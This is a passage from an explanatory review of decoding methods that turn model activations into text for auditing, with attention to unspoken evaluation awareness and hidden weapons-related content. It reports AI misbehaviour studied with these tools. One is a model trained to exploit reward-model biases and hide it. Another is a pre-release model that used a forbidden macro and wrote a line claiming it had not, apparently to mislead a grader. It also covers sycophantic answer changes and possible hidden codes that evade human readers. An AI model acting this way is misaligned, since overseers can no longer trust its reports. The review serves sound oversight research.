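For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A second language model, the grader, then judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation. One positive description out of 50 was enough to count the transcript as aware. The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the task. "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark, counted as awareness, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and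 agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for awareness in what the model itself wrote.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The tests were seven alignment evaluations, which look for harmful or deceptive behaviour, and nine capability evaluations. The controls were internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ordinary traffic from users who had agreed to its use in training. The controls also included traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which made the comparison harder because a real dangerous request can look like a safety test.

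Among the controls, the NLA flagged awareness in 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The verbalizer had probably picked up the subject of the conversation rather than a suspicion, which is the same mistake as reading concern with weapons into prompt A. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. NLA-measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's published figures include 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% on ordinary claude.ai use.

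Because one positive description is enough to flag a transcript, these percentages are very sensitive to rare errors. If each of the 50 tokens has an independent chance p of a false positive, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^50. This is about 5% when p is 0.1% and about 40% when p is 1%. Applying the same rule to mentions of weapons would require a very low error rate for each description.

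The second comparison used steering. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, then added this difference vector to the activations at every layer or subtracted it. On all six evaluations, NLA-measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it, even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions on which the model had voiced no suspicion. They also reanalysed transcripts from an earlier audit in which they had subtracted the vector at increasing strengths on nine evaluations. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, both NLA-measured awareness and the model's voiced suspicion fell steadily as the strength increased.

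Steering provides good evidence that the NLA can read this content when it is present. It is weaker evidence about the model's belief, because the researchers added the vector at the same layer the NLA reads, and the verbalizer may have been describing that vector directly.

For the third comparison, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just measured it in the lab. NLA-measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven after the rewrite, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The rewrite removed signs of a test that any reader could have noticed, so this comparison doesn't show that the NLA found anything a reader couldn't have found in the prompt.

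On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The researchers attribute this to the small sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, in which the suspicion takes up only a short stretch. But the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to where the model stated it. An NLA can therefore miss something the model is writing at that moment, and an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of weapons from its descriptions as evidence that the activations contain no weapons-related content.

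Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but is not calibrated, so a result of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. They acknowledge that probes might also work, as might asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer NLAs to a follow-up question because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. A verbalizer sees just one activation, so they think it has less opportunity to put clues together itself, though they call this speculation.

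### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The second major test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned in earlier work. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor wins by discovering that the model behaves oddly because it has learned of these documented errors in reward models and exploits them.

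Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor. It could talk to the target model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a search of the training data, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into directions from a learned dictionary. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the response mentioned "known reward model biases" or something similar.

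This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. They also didn't help auditors who could search only the early training data that included the invented study, because those auditors found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that depth for their general tests, so an auditor who did the same would have missed the objective. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in Taboo models. For six secret words, including "moon"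 and "snow", their NLA did better on activations from earlier layers than on those from the layer it was trained on. Giving it activations from 28 layers at once improved its results.

It is less clear where the content of the successful descriptions came from. The NLA's training texts did not include the invented study, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the misaligned model, which had learned about the study. So the verbalizer could have recognised a chocolate recipe in the activation and supplied "reward model biases" from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training the NLA brought out the model's latent knowledge, but that knowledge could have come from either the activation or the verbalizer.

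*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by applying NLAs trained for an original model to finetuned versions of it, without retraining the NLAs. When the NLAs described the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original's, they recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. They had never learned which word was secret, so they couldn't have supplied it from memory, except by a lucky guess.

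### Use in audits of new models

Anthropic has used NLAs to check new models before release. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. Bazzani and Mossing (the latter works at Anthropic) report that researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and again found apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

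Since the NLA paper appeared in May 2026, Anthropic has continued to report on its models' internal states in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, lists four topics for automated monitoring of activations: unspoken awareness of misbehaving, unspoken awareness of being evaluated or graded, unspoken negative reactions, and motives for stopping a task early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also has a section on white-box analyses, which examine a model's internals. Such analyses can use probes or sparse autoencoders as well as NLAs, so these headings alone don't show which method Anthropic used.

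Weapons are not among the four topics. The June card covers chemical and biological weapons under a separate heading, with tests of the model's capabilities. The published NLA readings from Anthropic's audits therefore give auditors examples of how to study unspoken suspicion or awareness of a grader, but no error rates for weapons.

### Hidden codes and false descriptions

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, an objection that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree with. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The two halves might also develop a subtler code, in which normal-looking English carries information a human reader can't see.

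To test for this, the researchers paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then gave the new versions to the reconstructor. If the information had been hidden in the exact words or their order, the FVE should have fallen sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. The FVE fell further when the researchers cut descriptions to two or three sentences or rewrote them to remove contradictions. These changes also remove real content, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code. Still, the researchers think that enough further training would probably produce one.

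Paraphrasing can't detect every code. Suppose the verbalizer and reconstructor had come to use "chemical weapons" for any formal text about toxic substances. The reconstructor could probably still rebuild the activation from a paraphrase such as "chemical arms", because it has nearly the same false meaning. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such cases in small artificial models, for which he knew the true content of every activation. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor relied on. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained independently, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true statements kept their effect. On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, he found that reconstruction survived paraphrasing but depended mostly on the general subject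 and very little on specific claims. His artificial models are far simpler than Claude, so they show that such codes can arise, not that Anthropic's NLAs contain them.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also succeed by copying. If the verbalizer wrote out the original text word for word, the reconstructor could process it and produce nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and their training contexts are longer, which rules out a complete copy, though they do see some word-for-word quotation. The length limit doesn't prevent complete copying of prompts like A to D, which are only a sentence or two long.

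In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, another group tested how far reconstruction corrects a bad warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote. In the first experiment, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of its 780 rounds. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage by the end of training. This is probably because descriptions have a limited length, and words that don't help distinguish one activation from another waste space.

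In the last experiment, Claude was told to make false statements loosely related to the text. Another Claude model then judged how many of the verbalizer's claims were true of the text.

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

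The NLA that started from false statements ended up with almost the same FVE as the ordinary one, although nearly everything it wrote was false. Training also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. One likely explanation for the similar FVE is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. These were small NLAs trained on little data, and their claims were much less accurate than those of the NLA for Opus 4.6. Still, the experiment shows that an NLA can reach a high FVE even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

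Reconstruction would therefore probably remove "weapons" from an NLA's descriptions if the verbalizer added the word to all of them. It might not remove the word if the verbalizer added it whenever the text was about pesticides, because the word would help the reconstructor tell pesticide texts from others, whether or not the target model connected pesticides with weapons.

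## The view that decoded text repeats the input or the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder can write "weapons" even if the target model never connected anything with weapons. It may recover the words of the prompt from the activation and answer from those, or answer from what it learned in its own training. Sceptics think these two explanations account for much of decoders' published success. They think an auditor learns nothing from a decoded statement about prompt A that isn't already in the prompt, and that a decoded statement about prompt B mostly reflects what language models in general associate with pesticides.

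The dispute is about privileged information, which is information about the target model that can't be obtained from its input text alone. For example, if a user asked about a pesticide and the target model linked it to weapons, that link would be privileged, but the user's question would not be, because anyone can read it in the prompt.

### Passing the tests without activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first checked whether the usual tests require privileged information. They used factual questions like those on which Pan and colleagues had reported large gains, such as naming the currency of a country that a phrase mentions. They trained decoders with Pan and colleagues' method from two open models of about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. They also put the questions to an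 ordinary copy of each model, which read the phrase as text and received no activations. The table gives the average share of correct answers across six kinds of question.

| Model | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Ordinary copy reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The ordinary copies did at least as well as the decoders, even though the scoring slightly disadvantaged them. An answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, and ordinary chat models tend to be wordier.

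These scores don't show whether the decoders used the target model's knowledge or their own, because either would be enough to answer the questions. A test that asked a decoder to identify a well-known nerve agent as a weapon would have the same flaw.

### Text inversion

A decoder can succeed without privileged information through text inversion, which means recovering the words near an activation and answering from them. To test whether activations contain enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. Given the activations of every token, this model reproduced unfamiliar texts almost word for word. Given a single activation, it usually kept the structure but lost the details, for example turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

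Li and colleagues then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the factual questions, along with the texts rebuilt from full sets of activations. The copy answered about 64% correctly on average, the same as the trained decoder. Text inversion could therefore explain the decoder's whole score, although the experiment doesn't show that the decoder worked this way.

There is more reason to suspect text inversion in activation oracles. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) point out in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that more than half of an oracle's training examples consist of predicting nearby words, so oracles should be good at recovering them. An oracle that recovered "Chemical Weapons Convention" from prompt A could correctly answer many questions about weapons. On prompt B, a decoder could make the kind of error that Li and colleagues saw with single activations. If it decoded "pesticide"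 as "toxic agent", much as the inversion model swapped one stadium for another, it could then write about weapons without any information about them from the target model.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the decoder lacked. They trained it on PersonaQA, a dataset of about 36,000 biographies and interviews describing 72 invented people. A decoder that had never seen these texts then had to give each person's country, favourite sport and other attributes from the target's activations on "My name is" followed by the person's name. Karvonen and colleagues later used a new version of this test.

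They made three versions of the dataset. In the plain version, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version the names and facts are all made up, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. For Llama, the results on country of origin were:

| Version | Ordinary model reading only the name | Trained decoder |
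|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues also compared the decoder's answers for the target trained on shuffled facts with the original facts. The decoder named the country that fits the name 94% of the time, and the country that the target had learned 3% of the time. It apparently recovered the name, or something close to it, and guessed the country that any language model would guess. A test on the plain version alone would have made the decoder look successful.

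They also tried the reverse, teaching the decoder invented facts and having it read activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never seen them. A faithful decoder should have scored 0. This one got between 12% and 45% of the answers right, depending on the attribute. Its average was 27%, slightly higher than the 24% that such a decoder reached when the target knew the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but none could have come from the target's knowledge.

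The zeros on the fantasy version are weaker evidence against the decoder than they seem. When prompted directly, the target could recall between 50% and 92% of the invented facts, depending on the attribute. However, completing "My name is" doesn't require a country, so the target may not have retrieved one by the layers that the decoder read. The decoder would also have had to spell out "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered. Every language model has encountered the word "weapons", so the shuffled version is a better guide to how well a decoder would detect that topic.

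Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used only small models and mostly question-answering tasks. They also trained their decoders much more narrowly than Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles, which did recover some finetuned facts. Decoders can therefore convey such privileged information, though they usually don't.

A decoder built from an unrelated model might make it easier to tell which model's knowledge an answer reflects. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but Ministral answered at most 20% of the factual questions correctly in any category. For now, researchers mostly have to rely on decoders that share the target model's origins and much of its knowledge.

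### A decoder that does its own reasoning

A decoder can also combine text inversion with its own knowledge. Chalnev, who developed the cycle-consistent decoder, points out that a decoder that has guessed the context can reason further from it. Suppose an auditor wants to know what a model has computed halfway through a calculation. If the decoder recovers the numbers in the problem, it can do the calculation itself while writing its description. The auditor then can't tell whether the target model had reached that result.

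The same thing could happen with the pesticide in prompt B. It would be harder to catch than simple copying, because the output would contain something that isn't in the prompt, which is what an auditor hopes to see.

The question can also influence the output. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to their factual questions. When a decoder read activations from a phrase about a New Zealand coin and the question said the currency must be the shekel, the output repeated the error, but when the question more tentatively suggested the forint, the output corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless rewording lowered the trained decoder's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, and by far more on some questions.

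### Vague and invented answers

To find out how useful oracles are outside the tests their developers chose, Jakkli and colleagues applied a published oracle for Qwen3-32B to the model's written reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A language model acting as judge classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. One frequent answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any maths problem. On prompt B, "the model is considering safety" would be just as generic, and an auditor could neither refute it nor learn anything from it.

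More specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer included fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. The oracle often identified roughly the right kind of problem (counting arrangements, counting objects) but the wrong subject. This matters for weapons because an oracle that made the same kind of error with prompt B might correctly detect a hazardous substance but name the wrong one.

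In another test, the target had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the target produced it. The oracle kept outputting "10" or "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle may have ranked the right number highly even though it output a different one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) raises the same possibility for hidden words.

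A wrong answer could also mean that the target hadn't computed the number yet. Chalnev checked for this in a similar test with his own decoder. A probe could read the first digit of the answer from activations on which the decoder failed, so those activations contained at least part of the information that the decoder missed.

### The same words with a different context

Jakkli and colleagues designed one test to distinguish reading words from reading internal states. They wrote 25 pairs of problems in which one version gave all the necessary facts and the other left something out. From the target's reasoning they picked 54 neutral passages, such as "That means we only need to", which don't indicate whether the problem was complete. They then asked the oracle whether the target was missing information.

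| Problem | Words that the oracle's activations came from | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

In the third condition, the researchers inserted the exact words from the complete case into the target's reasoning about the incomplete problem. The oracle therefore read the same tokens as in the first condition, but in a different context. It gave the same yes/no answer in 53 of 54 cases and correctly named the missing fact at most once.

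The test resembles comparing prompts C and D, the two bakery prompts. An oracle that responded only to the copied words couldn't tell them apart.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. Counting yes/no answers hides any change in the oracle's probabilities that is too small to flip the answer. The target also may not represent the missing fact at those tokens, in which case even a perfect oracle could not have read it from the activations there.

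Bauer and colleagues have since included a test of this type in their oracle benchmark. It checks whether an oracle's answers differ meaningfully when the same tokens come from different contexts. They report a significant improvement for their own oracles, which they trained on new data meant to prevent text inversion. This is good evidence that a better-trained oracle uses more than the local words, but weaker evidence of privileged information, because attention carries earlier words forward into later activations. An oracle could pass by recovering those earlier words, just as it could tell C from D by recovering the instruction.

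### Why a model changes its mind

Models that reason in writing often backtrack, for example by writing "Wait" and checking an earlier step. The reason may not be obvious from the preceding text, so backtracking is a natural place to look for information that is in the activations but not in the text. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 examples of backtracking and gave the oracle the activations of a few tokens around each one.

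The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 230 cases. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone. About 100 cases remained, or 4% to 5% of all cases. In these, the oracle may have found something that a reader of the text would have missed.

To check this, the researchers edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, while keeping the tokens that the oracle read the same. Many edits didn't produce usable backtracking, which left only 15 cases. The oracle gave the new reason in eight of them, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the point where it was reading. In one of these, the target was checking that 17 × 23 is 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer was that the target was unsure about the digits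 beyond the last one, but the text immediately before already stated that the check covered only the units digit. In the other seven cases, the oracle either kept its old answer or gave a wrong one.

The oracle did better on multiple-choice questions. It picked the right description of what was happening from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the words at that point. The test had only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

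Bauer and colleagues argue that tests like these give the oracle too few activations. On a backtracking task with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last token and 2.10 when it read the last 50. The ordinary Qwen3-8B, answering from the full text, scored about the same as the oracle with 20 tokens and lower than the oracle with 50.

A longer stretch of activations also makes text inversion easier, as the near-perfect reconstructions by Li and colleagues show. Inversion alone can't explain why the oracle beat an ordinary model that already had the whole text. But the oracle was trained on a million examples that the ordinary model was not, and this practice in answering questions may have helped. A fairer comparison would give the text to a model with the same training as the oracle.

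Bauer and colleagues briefly tried this and found similar performance. They mention it only in a footnote and say they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They think that if it held up on all tasks, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model, but would have no advantage for monitoring. For the sceptics, a fuller test may be the most important missing experiment, because an auditor who could learn as much about prompt B from a trained model reading the conversation would have little reason to use a decoder for that.

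### Censored topics

Jakkli and colleagues' experiment on politically censored topics is the closest published work to a weapons readout. They had previously shown that Chinese models such as Qwen3-32B have learned facts about sensitive events, including the Tiananmen Square crackdown, but either refuse to discuss them or give false accounts. Similarly, a safety-trained model has learned things about weapons that its training discourages it from disclosing. In both cases, an auditor might want to recover the undisclosed information.

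Jakkli and colleagues compared three sources of answers about what the target was hiding: the oracle with the target's activations, the oracle without any activations, and an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation as text. Their answers were comparable. On two of the three sensitive prompts, the ordinary copy gave more detail about the censored material than the oracle with activations did. The oracle always distinguished sensitive prompts from everyday ones, but the researchers call this a low bar, and the prompts named their topics openly.

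The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts as the target. If its output describes the target as hiding something about an event, that description may come from the activation or from the oracle's own knowledge of what Qwen models tend to hide. The experiment can't distinguish the two sources. Technical detail in a weapons readout would be just as ambiguous, and an auditor might wrongly take its presence as evidence that it came from the target.

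The oracle without activations was also more forthcoming than the oracle with them. Jakkli and colleagues conclude that oracle training had made the model less reticent, probably because it rewards answers to all kinds of questions. So a decoder may write more openly about weapons than its target would, and the difference need not reflect anything the target was thinking. A developer would therefore need to restrict access to such a decoder's output as carefully as to the target's.

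A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, proposes that researchers routinely check their oracles by running them without activations. If an oracle writes the same sentence about chemical weapons without an activation, the sentence is not evidence about the target. The check would not catch a decoder that recovers "pesticide" from the activation and supplies the rest itself, since that decoder needs the activation. The censored-topics experiment does not rule out such a decoder either, because its prompts are more like A, where the topic is in the text, than B.

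### The dispute over sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it changes its answer to please the user. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer if the user hinted at a preference. In its written reasoning, the model defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish these transcripts from others in which the user gave no hint.

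The researchers measured its performance with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen sycophantic transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every sycophantic transcript scores above every ordinary one. When the oracle read the target's whole response, its AUC was 0.60. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its training data, which probably inflated the figure.

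Bauer and colleagues attribute such poor results largely to a bias in oracles built from Qwen models, which often answer "No" whatever the question. An oracle that gave "Yes" a probability of 20% on every sycophantic transcript and 10% on every other would always answer "No". Its accuracy on a balanced set would be 50%, but its AUC would be 1 because the probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. In their own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.83.

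The bias is real and important, but it can't explain the 0.60, because that figure is already an AUC. The two tests also used different models. Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which is a quarter the size of Jakkli and colleagues' model. The wording of the questions, the transcripts and the tokens may also have differed. Chance may explain part of the gap too. Jakkli and colleagues describe a test set of ten prompts with a hint and ten without. If the 0.60 comes from only 20 transcripts, its standard error is about 0.13 by a common approximation, so the true value could be close to chance or above 0.8.

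Neither figure shows that the oracle detected a wish to please. In the test by Jakkli and colleagues, the user's hint appeared in every sycophantic transcript and in no others. An oracle could have scored well by recovering the hint from the activations, even if it recovered nothing about why the target changed its answer.

An auditor asking an oracle about weapons shouldn't rely on a written "No". A better test would compare the probability of "Yes" on prompt B with its probability on harmless prompts about other household products. This might reveal a difference that doesn't show in the written answers, though text inversion could still be responsible for it.

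### Signals that the text does not carry

One of the sceptics' own experiments was a clear success for the oracle. Jakkli and colleagues steered a target model by adding a "pirate" vector to its activations. At low strengths, the model's writing hardly changed and a language model that read the output did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. It can't have done so by recovering the prompt, which was the same with and without the vector.

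Jakkli and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why oracles do well on models finetuned to have a secret. Such finetuning may push a model's activations steadily in one direction, much as a steering vector does. If so, decoders can convey privileged information when the signal is strong and constant, as it might be in a model with a persistent fixation on weapons.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested something close to this. They finetuned small models to have a fixation on military submarines or a preference for Italian food, then took activations from prompts unrelated to either. An oracle built from an ordinary model could detect both traits. An oracle built from a model with the submarine fixation detected the preference for Italian food about as well as the ordinary oracle did, but it rarely detected the submarine fixation in other models. Likewise, the oracle built from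 a model that preferred Italian food could detect the submarine fixation but rarely detected the food preference in other models.

This complicates the sceptics' account, because if decoders simply repeated what they had learned in training, the submarine oracle should have reported submarines everywhere. Fornasiere and colleagues suspect instead that an oracle learns to ignore anything present in all the activations it trains on, because no training answer depends on it. A decoder's origins can therefore add weapons to a description or keep them out. If safety training gave a model a slight, constant concern with weapons, an oracle built from that model would probably not mention it, and an auditor may not have an earlier version of the model from which to build another oracle.

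They found the same blind spot in Taboo models, where an oracle built from a model with a given secret word did much worse at naming that word. None of their oracles, including the one built from the ordinary model, recovered any secret word from prompts unrelated to the game.

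## How far a decoded topic can be trusted, and when a probe does better

Decoders often get the subject of a text right and its details wrong. For prompt A, the question about the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an NLA might describe an article on chemical weapons that quotes a British diplomat. The prompt is about chemical weapons but mentions no diplomat, so an auditor who can read it would accept the subject and ignore the quotation. For prompt B, the question about storing pesticide, the auditor can't check the subject this way. If the description mentions both weapons and a diplomat, the invented diplomat is a reason to doubt the weapons too. How much doubt it justifies depends on whether decoders invent subjects as often as details.

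### True themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied false claims in descriptions from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran the NLA on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each description into claims and labeled each claim by how specific it was and whether the text supported it. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

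| Kind of claim | Example | Share that the text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

The researchers who ran the Carthage experiments give these percentages for Anthropic's results. The text supported themes much more often than names or details, but more than a third of the themes still had no support.

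Most of the false claims were related to the subject. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the NLA named a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. An error like this does little harm in a description of a history article. But pesticides and chemical weapons are related subjects, so a verbalizer that makes the same kind of error could write "weapons" for an activation that represents only a poisonous product.

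Themes are also easier to get right because they rule out less. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* offers a way to measure this. If μ(c) is the share of activations for which a claim c is true, the claim's informativeness is

I(c) = −log μ(c)

The fewer activations a claim is true of, the more informative it is. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, "the model is processing text" scores 0 because it is true of every activation, a claim true of one activation in eight scores 3, and a claim true of one in 1,024 scores 10. Weapons are a theme, but a rare one in ordinary traffic, so "weapons" is a riskier guess than "household safety", and the 64% average may be too high for claims about weapons.

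Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that they checked only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's cognition. "Chemical weapons" is a claim about the input on prompt A, but on prompt B it would be a claim about something the target model had added. Nobody knows how often claims of the second kind are true, because there is no text to check them against. Sparse autoencoders, which analyse the activation itself, provide some indirect support. Their output generally agreed with the NLA's descriptions, although these were often more specific than the broad concepts that sparse autoencoders capture.

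The theme of an activation oracle's answer deserves less trust, because it may come from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues finetuned the Opus 4.6 verbalizer into an oracle, rewording the questions shifted its scores by up to 10%. In one test, they asked the oracle about the model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They found such fabrications harder to spot than an NLA's.

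### Recurrence and reconstruction as checks

An auditor can check a claim by comparing the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim in the final one. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. They therefore give a specific claim more weight when it recurs, and otherwise recommend reading descriptions for their themes.

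This check works best if the verbalizer's invented details vary from token to token. If training had led the verbalizer to associate pesticide with weapons, however, it could mention weapons in all ten descriptions of prompt B, and those ten mentions would be little better evidence than one.

Real content can also appear only once. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs' descriptions of Taboo models mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when a target model made up a fact or a status report because a tool it needed was broken, descriptions of any token in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. An auditor who ignored one-off mentions would probably catch the made-up report but miss the secret word. An unspoken weapons topic could follow either pattern.

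Where a mention appears can also affect what it means. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. They then used another method, which traces how parts of the computation affect the output, and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

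Reconstruction provides a different check, because deleting a claim from the description should make the rebuilt activation less accurate if the claim reflects the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims reduced accuracy more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably. Deleting false claims related to the subject also reduced accuracy more than deleting unrelated false ones. So this check would be better at catching the mention of the British diplomat than a false mention of weapons in a description of pesticide storage.

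*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures how well one released NLA can distinguish such near misses. The NLA's own reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of several competing descriptions, and the description whose rebuilt activation came closest to the real one won. Across 40 conversations, the NLA's description of an activation beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the competitor was the same description with one claim changed to something false, the original won only 60.2% of the time. This second test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

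This test may understate the reconstructor's ability because it treats the NLA's own description as true, when some of the claims it replaced may already have been false. In those cases, the original description would not necessarily produce a better reconstruction than the altered one. Even so, the result suggests that changing "pesticide" to "chemical weapon" in a description of prompt B might hardly affect the reconstruction.

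Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims through training. After 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained their NLAs for another 50 rounds with an extra reward. To set this reward, a language model checked the claims in each description against the text. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. But when they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

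Even the short version made the NLAs worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations by steering. Possibly the judge counted mentions of these concepts as false because they were not in the text, and so taught the verbalizer to leave them out. The same could happen to an unspoken link between pesticide and weapons. An NLA trained this way might invent fewer weapons topics but also miss more real ones.

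### What a false start does to the theme

The experiments with altered warm starts test whether an NLA's themes depend on the summaries it learned from. Claude worked a love of Carthage into one set of summaries, but the theme faded quickly during reinforcement learning. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage was 9% after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. The few remaining mentions showed no affection for the city, and one referred to graduates of Carthage College.

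The NLA that started from deliberately false summaries still produced almost entirely false claims after training, but these could be close to the text's subject. One test text was a blog post about exercise machines that broke off at "exer", partway through the word "exercise". The ordinary NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, and the NLA that started from false summaries described a book about exercise for rehabilitation. The details in both descriptions were made up, but the general subject and the final fragment were correct.

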